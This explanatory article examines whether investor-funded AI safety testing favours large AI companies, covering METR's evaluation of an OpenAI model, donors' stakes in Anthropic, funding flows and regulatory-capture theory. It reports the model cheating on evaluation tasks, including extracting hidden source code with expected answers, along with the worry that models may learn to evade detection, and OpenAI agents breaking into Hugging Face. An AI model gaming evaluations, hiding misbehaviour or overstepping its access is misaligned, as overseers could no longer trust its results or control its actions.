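# Do AI safety tests funded by investors in AI companies protect the largest companies?

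## How dangerous-capability testing works, and what the alternatives are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as aiding a weapons project, carrying out a cyberattack or acting without human control. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests on their own models, usually before release. They also let some third parties test the models, including nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, in Berkeley, California), private firms, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The practice is new; METR published its first work of this kind, on GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023.

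Some of the largest donors to AI safety work also hold stakes in Anthropic and other AI companies, or have put such stakes into their foundations. Critics say this overlap helps explain why safety philanthropy favours testing over remedies that would burden the large companies more. Funders and evaluators answer that the holdings do not influence the work and that the tests constrain the companies. Much of the argument depends on what a test involves, who decides how to act on the result, and what critics would do instead.

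### One evaluation, from access to release

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, to a small group of customers. METR (2026) published its evaluation of the model the same day.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's own written policy, set in advance, on which capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds for it. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during its development. METR had earlier prototyped the idea of basing safeguards on measured capabilities, and many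 developers have since adopted policies built on it.

For the evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model without having a copy of it. OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the raw reasoning that the model writes before it answers, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement. Evaluators had less access in 2023, when METR's team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its launch. The team never had the final version and could not train the model further to see what else it might do. METR later insisted that nobody should regard that exercise as an audit.

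METR then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks, graded by how long a skilled person needs to finish them. The test is meant to measure a "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The measurement went badly because the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

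The time horizon therefore depends on how one scores cheating attempts. If they count as failures, it is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If they count as successes, it exceeds 270 hours, far outside the range that the suite can measure reliably. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

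METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for "AI Self-Improvement", the part of OpenAI's framework that deals with AI systems speeding up AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it. The conclusion was therefore an expert judgement based partly on the developer's own data, rather than a test score compared with a fixed cutoff.

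OpenAI also compared the model with its thresholds, and only this comparison had consequences. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own, so OpenAI placed it below Critical for cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI treated it as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and as below High for self-improvement. METR had addressed only the higher of the two self-improvement thresholds.

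Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In this case OpenAI added safeguards, including classifiers that check the model's output as it appears, and gave a few trusted partners access first.

OpenAI's leadership had the power to stop the release, but METR did not. METR could not even be sure it would be free to publish a warning, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reported that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of OpenAI's review. It praised the exercise as a prototype but warned readers not to mistake it for "robust formal oversight or accountability".

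The US government's position is less clear. OpenAI kept the preview small at the government's request, and objected in the same announcement to such a process becoming the long-term default. This was only a request, but the government had recently given Anthropic an order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic traced the government's concern to a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards and called the issue narrow. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026)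 reproduced. The government was able to take a model off the market, but it did so under export law, outside any testing regime.

### Voluntary tests, mandatory tests and closer access

A testing regime can be mandatory at some steps and voluntary at others. A law may determine whether a test happens, who sets the threshold, who learns the result, and what the developer must do after a bad result, or it may determine only one of these. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was voluntary at every step. OpenAI chose to allow it, wrote the thresholds, reviewed the text and decided what followed.

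California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes part of this compulsory. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek fines if they do not, so the act in effect makes a company's own policy legally binding. Developers still set the thresholds in their frameworks, and they need not hire an outside evaluator. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. A Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign, describes one way to comply. Both laws exempt developers below a threshold of computing power or revenue from these duties. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go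 beyond those rules.

Where no law guarantees access, outside groups can test a model before release only if its developer agrees. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations by the group, twelve of them carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from two Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters, so METR did not need permission.

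Testers also cannot answer some questions with short tests through an API. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught it. If testers saw less misbehavior in a later model, training might have fixed the problem, or the model might have learned to escape detection. METR argued that an ordinary pre-deployment test cannot distinguish between these explanations because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

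An embedded evaluator is meant to supply that access by having its staff work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Bank inspectors have similar access but more power, because they work for an authority that can issue orders and METR's staff do not.

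Two METR studies of Anthropic suggest how much access matters. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of API access, to judge how far the model might speed up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company's internal measures showed no sustained, AI-driven doubling of its pace of development, and that outside testing was consistent with this. METR also spent about eleven weeks on a deeper study, using internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that help from AI explained much of the gain, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

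The two findings cover different periods and do not measure quite the same thing, so they do not flatly contradict each other. Still, API tests alone could hardly have produced the November estimate. Readers cannot fully check it either: in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. (The study began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it.)

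An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check AI developers against safety criteria. The government could withdraw the licence if the checks were poor, and developers would no longer set the criteria alone. How passing affects a developer depends on the statute. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have given developers certified by an IVO some protection in civil lawsuits.

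### Three other ways to hold AI companies to account

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A court may hold responsible the company that built the model or the one that put it into a product. Liability can also affect what companies do before release, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, in a federal court in Florida after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the app's characters. She argued, among other things, that the product was defective. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The case did not require a regulator to define a dangerous capability in advance, but it could be brought only after someone had been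 harmed, and Garcia had to trace that harm to the product.

A present-harms audit checks a deployed system for harms already occurring, such as discrimination, privacy breaches or unsafe advice. It often applies to the organisation that uses the system rather than the one that trained it. For example, under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, an employer in the city may use software to screen job candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no ratio at which the employer must stop using the tool.

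Structural remedies, such as break-ups, merger bans and duties to give rivals access, change who owns or controls a market. They act on a company's market position, whatever its models can do, so their timing depends on events in the market. An authority can block a merger before it closes, for example, or a court can step in after years of dominance. In 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 he refused, but he ordered the company to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and barred exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini AI app. Orders like this address lost competition, which weapons tests do not, but they do nothing directly about a model that helps someone build a weapon.

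A government could use all of these approaches at once, and one company could face a capability test, a lawsuit, an audit and an antitrust order in the same year. The dispute is over where money and political attention go, and whether progress on testing holds back the other approaches.

### The charge, taken apart

Critics often put their case in a single phrase, regulatory capture: the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. As applied to AI safety philanthropy, the phrase packs together four claims:

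1. Donors to AI safety work have a stake in AI companies.
2. That stake shapes what they choose to fund.
3. What they fund shapes the rules that governments adopt.
4. Those rules favour incumbents, the frontier developers already established in the market, over smaller or later entrants.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Financial records can show that someone is an investor-donor, a person or foundation that holds or has given away a stake in an AI company and also funds safety work, but not why that donor pays for testing. A person who has long believed that AI could cause a catastrophe might for that reason both back a company that promises to be careful and fund evaluators to watch it, and the investments and grants would look the same if the motive were profit.

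A donor's motives don't determine whether its grants influence the rules. A donor could steer grants for selfish reasons and gain nothing because legislators listened to someone else, while work funded in good faith could become the template for a statute. The effect on competition doesn't depend on who proposed a rule or why. A fixed compliance cost burdens a small firm more than a large one, unless the law exempts the small firm. But a rule that incumbents welcomed can also turn out to restrict them the most.

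The full accusation, that investors use safety philanthropy to protect their companies, is true only if all four claims are true. Some critics make a narrower argument. They may argue only that testing laws entrench large developers, and say nothing about the donors' motives. Evidence that the donors are sincere would not rebut that argument.

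## What the funders own and what they pay for

Three funders of AI safety work invested in Anthropic in 2021, when the company raised its first $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. The first claim in the capture charge, that donors to AI safety work have a stake in AI companies, is therefore true. It is much harder to find out how large the stakes are, who owns them now, and how much of these donors' money reaches the people who test Anthropic's models.

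### The stakes in Anthropic

Some accounts credit Moskovitz with leading the first round, which is wrong. Singh, in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, names Tallinn as the lead investor and gives the company's value at the time as $461 million. (The Estonian business daily has a higher figure, $623 million, in Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025).)

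Most public information about Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic comes from Forbes, which Protos cites in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the shares into a nonprofit it did not name in early 2025. By November 2025, Forbes estimated that the shares were worth $500 million. Forbes later put the holding at no more than 0.8% of the company.

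Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and 0.8% of that is about $7.7 billion. The company went public in November at $83 a share. At that price, it was worth about $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar claims, or $1.1 trillion without them (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The same 0.8% would be worth $12 billion or $8.8 billion, respectively. The shares rose sharply on their first day, then fell back, and were trading just below $83 on 26 November (Bourgi, *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO*).

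The true value could be much lower than these upper limits. Anthropic's funding round of late 2025 valued the company at $183 billion. If Forbes used that valuation, its $500 million estimate implied a stake of about 0.27%, a third of the later upper limit. That stake would be worth roughly $3 billion to $4 billion at the flotation price, and somewhat less after allowing for the shares Anthropic has issued since.

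Moskovitz says the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. It isn't clear which legal entity he means. He and Tuna give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as the couple's grantmaking arm and is now a legally separate organisation that also advises other donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not go to Coefficient. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion of assets in its latest available tax filing. It grouped its private investments into general categories, and Protos did not find Anthropic named in the filing.

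NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* describes Moskovitz as joining Anthropic's 2021 funding round "through Open Philanthropy", but the company's announcement listed him as an individual.

The size of the stake matters more for the couple's giving than for Anthropic. Near the upper limit, it would be worth about as much as everything Good Ventures reported owning. Even if Moskovitz cannot profit personally, how much he and Tuna can give away may now depend heavily on Anthropic's share price. He also has links to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, invested in Moskovitz's software company Asana in 2016, and both men backed the fusion company Helion in 2021, according to Newsio.

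Tallinn holds his stake through his investment firm, Metaplanet, and its size is not public. He told Äripäev's technology section in 2025 that several later funding rounds had diluted it considerably. NDTV Profit, drawing on CNBC's reporting, put his potential gain in the tens of billions of dollars, depending on the size of the stake. A $20 billion stake would be about 1.3% of the company at the flotation price. Äripäev's 2024 rich list had valued his whole fortune at €474 million. Because an investment firm holds the shares, Tallinn could profit from them personally, whereas Moskovitz says he cannot profit personally from his.

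Schmidt has not disclosed his stake either. His fortune comes mainly from Google stock, and Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic after its flotation, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*. He therefore has an indirect interest in Anthropic, as well as an interest in Google's own AI models.

None of the three donors controls Anthropic through these shares. Its seven founders jointly own a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

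### The grants

Coefficient has given away about $7 billion so far, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, and expects to give $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Roughly half of this year's money is for global health charities. AI safety receives a much smaller share. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, estimates that Coefficient and its predecessor have directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all the funding that anyone has tracked. (The essay later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes, which is a mistake.)

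One large recipient is Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems even if they try to evade control. Coefficient awarded it $36,566,000 in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, and METR now lists him among its staff. Such funding can arrive unevenly. Redwood reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, and covered the gap from its reserves.

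Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI capabilities and runs benchmarks, also depends on Coefficient. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $34.6 million in grants since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

Coefficient also pays for policy work and journalism. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it gave $55 million in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises governments on technology policy. In 2023 it gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US government. It supplied nearly half the operating revenue of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, between 2022 and 2023. It has made two direct grants totaling $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes the news site Transformer.

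Critics also point to the groups that Coefficient does not fund. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most capable models. She has accused Coefficient of denying her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests", as reported in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The absence of a grant cannot confirm that motive, because Coefficient may have thought a pause unwise or the group ineffective.

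Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies on outside advisers to recommend grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the fund has distributed about $150 million since 2019 and that Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates the safety practices of AI companies, including Anthropic. The fund's policy grants include $189,000 in 2023 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. The fund also gave $170,000 in 2025 to a responsible-AI lab at Cornell University. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, launched a $10 million programme of AI safety research in 2025. It is also one of METR's donors, but METR does not publish the amount.

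### Holden Karnofsky

The closest personal tie between Coefficient and Anthropic is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In January 2025, after leaving Open Philanthropy, he joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). He led the rewrite of that policy in February 2026.

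His household has a large stake in the company. Daniela Amodei held 241.4 million shares before the IPO, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares*, and at $83 each they were worth about $20 billion. She and the other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

The new policy recommends that major developers commission reviews of their safety claims from outsiders with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky acknowledged that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic has directly influenced Coefficient's grants, but criticizes the lack of any mechanism to rule it out.

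### METR's money

METR split from its parent organization, the Alignment Research Center, in late 2023. Open Philanthropy had given the center $1.515 million in 2022. METR says it never used this money for its own operations.

METR describes the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED, as its first funder on an institutional scale. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for METR and RAND to jointly develop and run dangerous-capability evaluations, including about $17 million for METR. In 2024 METR received $13.6 million in contributions from all sources.

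Tallinn's fund has supplied much less, up to $752,000. Most of that was a 2025 award of $120,000, plus up to $428,000 to match other donors' gifts, according to a copy of the fund's records in Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. Recorded funding from Moskovitz's and Tallinn's giving over METR's whole history totals less than $2.3 million, including the 2022 grant to the parent body.

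That total leaves out anything they may have contributed to METR's latest and largest round. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to the Chinese edition of its news page (*动态*). The summary there gives the purpose of the money but not the names of the donors. METR separately publishes a list of supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and several wealthy individuals. The list has no amounts or dates, so it can't be used to attribute any of the $71 million to a named donor.

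Even a full list of amounts might not show where the money came from. METR's supporters include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which combine gifts from many people. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* lists as an Anthropic investor. We can't tell from the firm's investment whether those individuals own Anthropic shares.

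The $71 million is also not an annual budget. Protos doubled this six-month total to get "annualized" commitments of $142 million, but donors often promise money over several years, and the next six months of fundraising may not bring in as much.

### Donations, fees or taxes

METR depends on donations because it refuses most other funding. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employees used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies, so it still depends on them for something valuable.

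Apollo Research, a British evaluator known for its tests of deception in AI models, charges for its work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It does not accept pay that depends on the result, or grants and investments from organisations it tests. Fees give an evaluator income that no philanthropist can withdraw, but they also make the tested company a customer. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, losing one would hurt, so an evaluator may worry about getting the next contract even when its pay does not depend on the result.

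Government money avoids both problems. The UK AI Security Institute employs its own testers with public money, and in 2023 Britain committed an initial £100 million to the body that became the institute. But ministers have their own interests. In 2025 the British government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, partly to bring their models into public services. Berger also told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Berger's employer funds the nonprofit alternative, which gives him some interest in saying this, but AI companies do pay far more than governments can.

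Many organisations combine these types of funding. The British institute helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. Epoch AI takes money from both Coefficient and AI companies.

An evaluator that turns down developers' fees still has to pay its researchers. If government contracts cover only a small part of the cost, donors must cover the rest, and each restriction on who can donate makes the evaluator more dependent on the remaining donors. Few people give millions of dollars to study whether humans might lose control of AI. Some of those who do, including Tallinn, also invested early in Anthropic because of the same concern. METR's published ban applies to employees of frontier developers, and Tallinn is an outside shareholder. Refusing developers' fees therefore removes one conflict of interest but makes another more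 likely. This may still be worthwhile, because a donor with a small stake in one company has less to gain from a favourable report than the company itself.

### Kevin Bass's allegations

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, published a long post on X about METR and Anthropic and called for a congressional investigation. The post had nearly five million views when Protos reported on it, though Protos had not checked whether it was true. Bass argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund the organisations that support METR, and that METR then reviews Anthropic favourably. He also argued that the same money pays for alarming journalism that raises the value of the shares. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

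| Bass's claim | What the records support |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz has a stake in Anthropic | **Documented.** He says that a foundation holds all of it. |
| The stake helps fund Good Ventures and Coefficient | **Unknown.** Most of Coefficient's money so far came from Facebook wealth, and Berger denies that the shares went to Coefficient. |
| Good Ventures and Coefficient support METR | **Wrong as an account of recorded grants.** The one on record went to METR's parent body in 2022, and METR names neither among its supporters. Whether they give through pooled funds is unknown. |
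| METR ultimately relies on Moskovitz | **Unknown, with nothing on record to support it.** METR does not publish how much each donor gives. |
| Coefficient funds the Tarbell Center | **Documented.** Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, and says donors do not control its reporting. |
| Coverage of AI risk is meant to raise the value of the shares | **Unknown.** This is an allegation of motive. |

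Bass also portrayed METR's work for Anthropic as if METR were improperly on the company's payroll. METR says it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and nothing in the public record contradicts this. Tax filings can't settle his charge that METR's reviews are suspiciously positive, because that depends on what METR wrote about Anthropic.

The link between Moskovitz and METR is therefore the weakest part of Bass's argument, and most of the rest depends on it. METR could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the individual amounts that make up the $71 million and naming the original donors to any pooled funds. Bass has not shown that Moskovitz contributed a substantial amount, though outsiders cannot rule it out without that information.

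### The money still to come

Current donors' stakes are small compared with what Anthropic's own shareholders have promised to give away. The founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Transformer had estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. The pledges are not legally binding. Anthropic has also issued nearly 847 million shares, worth about $70 billion at $83 each, to a subsidiary it set up for public benefit. Many employees will also be able to donate, but most cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

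Berger told Smith in September that new giving from AI fortunes could reach "$40-ish billion" a year. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, but said it would be less than a tenth of all American philanthropy. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy, and assumed they would spend 10% of it, or $37 billion, each year. If valuations doubled and donors spent faster, the annual total could approach $100 billion. Berger's estimate assumed that both companies would go public in 2026, but OpenAI has not yet done so and may list next year.

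Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, let alone to evaluators. Smith expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money, and describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much Coefficient would receive, and rejected the suggestion that it was becoming "the Anthropic Foundation".

The Next Web pointed out that if AI shares fall, the budget for outside scrutiny of AI companies will fall too. That was much less true when Facebook wealth paid for most of Coefficient's grants. The new money would also weaken the separation that METR has tried to maintain. METR bans donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, but an employee who gives to a pooled fund and lets its managers choose the recipients may not be directing the money, even if some of it goes to METR.

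## The case that testing rules protect large companies

The claim that testing rules favour incumbents draws on an economic theory that predates chatbot testing by decades. Under this theory, a company might support a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals enough to leave the company better off.

### How a costly rule can raise profits

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that established firms gain more from control over entry than from cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share of the money. His best-known example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since Congress created it in 1938. The article became the standard reference for regulatory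 capture, although Stigler never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Another of Stigler's cases looks more like a safety rule. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. Heavy trucks damage roads, so the limits had a real public purpose, but railroads also wanted them because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where the roads were better, which fits the purpose of protecting them, and also where railroads carried freight over longer distances and had less to fear from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

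Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. He had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government and expected companies to oppose the expensive ones, but some feared that he would succeed in getting rid of them. Yandle compared these companies to bootleggers who liked laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for those laws on moral grounds, and the bootleggers gained a day without legal competition. The Baptists were sincere, and the two groups did not need to conspire.

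Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modeled when such a rule benefits a dominant firm that competes with small rivals. When a rule raises the rivals' costs, they produce less at any given price, and the dominant firm can charge more. The dominant firm gains if the price it can get for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost.

The size of that price rise depends on the rivals and the customers. Let *m* be the increase in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, *s* the amount by which their output responds to a change in price, and *d* the amount by which customers cut their purchases. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant, then for a small change the price rises by

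Δp = m × s / (s + d)

If the rule adds $1 to the rivals' cost per unit, and *s* and *d* are equal, the price rises by 50 cents. A dominant firm whose own average cost rises by 10 cents then earns 40 cents more on every unit. If customers would leave at the slightest price increase, *d* is very large and the firm gains almost nothing. Salop and Scheffman gave the example of a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

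A fixed testing bill, which stays the same however much a developer sells, does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so rivals already in the market have no immediate reason to raise their prices. It can still drive a small rival out or deter a new one from entering. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, noted that a potential entrant looks at its average cost, which includes such bills, when deciding whether to enter.

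They also conceded that economists had little evidence that this kind of profit-seeking explained safety and environmental laws. A rule can both benefit the public and enrich some producers. Their model is more useful for ruling out the profit motive. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs enough to be profitable for a company, the hope of hurting rivals cannot explain why that company supports it.

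### A $10 million test

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run the same dangerous-capability evaluations, at a cost of $10 million a year. (These figures are illustrative.) A company with $65 billion in revenue would spend about 0.015% of it on the tests. A company with $50 million in revenue would spend 20%, a share 1,300 times as large. If its profit margin had been below 20%, the small company would now lose money. It might close or sell itself to a larger rival, and the expected cost might deter some founders from starting a company at all.

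The large company could recover its $10 million by raising prices 0.015%, if it lost no customers. Otherwise it would have to win business from the firms that left the market. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs $50 million in new sales. That equals the small company's total sales, so taking all of them would only cover the cost of the tests. The large company would profit if the law removed several small firms, or stopped one that would have grown into a serious competitor.

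The usual precedents are drug approval and banking. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small innovators can. Peltzman also blamed the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, for the exit of many small banks. He accepted that such rules might do good on balance, but argued that they can still reduce competition. The number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, however, so the Act may explain only some of the exits.

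### From Andreessen to Sacks

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought Yandle's comparison into the AI debate in June 2023 with *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). His Baptists were people who sincerely fear AI. His bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He added that people who receive a salary or a grant to spread alarm about AI are probably bootleggers too. Yandle had not made this claim, which extends his theory about companies to accuse the nonprofits around them.

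His firm later made the argument part of its political programme. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) accused incumbents of seeking regulation that would keep start-ups out. Their colleague McCune (2025) wrote in *The Precautionary Empire* that philanthropic networks and established corporations were paying for much of the advocacy behind new AI rules. He also cited Dodd-Frank, saying that more than a thousand community banks had closed since it passed.

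Other critics worried more about open-source AI. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the AI research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". He accused them of creating fear of human extinction for that reason, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge on X that month against Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

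Ng was objecting to licensing proposals, under which a company would need permission to build AI. Licensing is a much higher barrier than a duty to run tests and publish the results, and Ng said he supported "thoughtful regulation". But a testing law could still exclude open-weight models without banning them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can check outputs for dangerous content and close the accounts of people who misuse it. A developer cannot do either once people have downloaded the model. If a law required these safeguards before release, closed developers would already have them, but open-weight developers could not comply. Such a law would resemble the product standard in Salop and Scheffman's example.

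In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, about his fears of advanced AI. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Anthropic had just backed SB 53, the bill that became California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture* (The Decoder) reports that it was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. Clark answered Sacks that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone.

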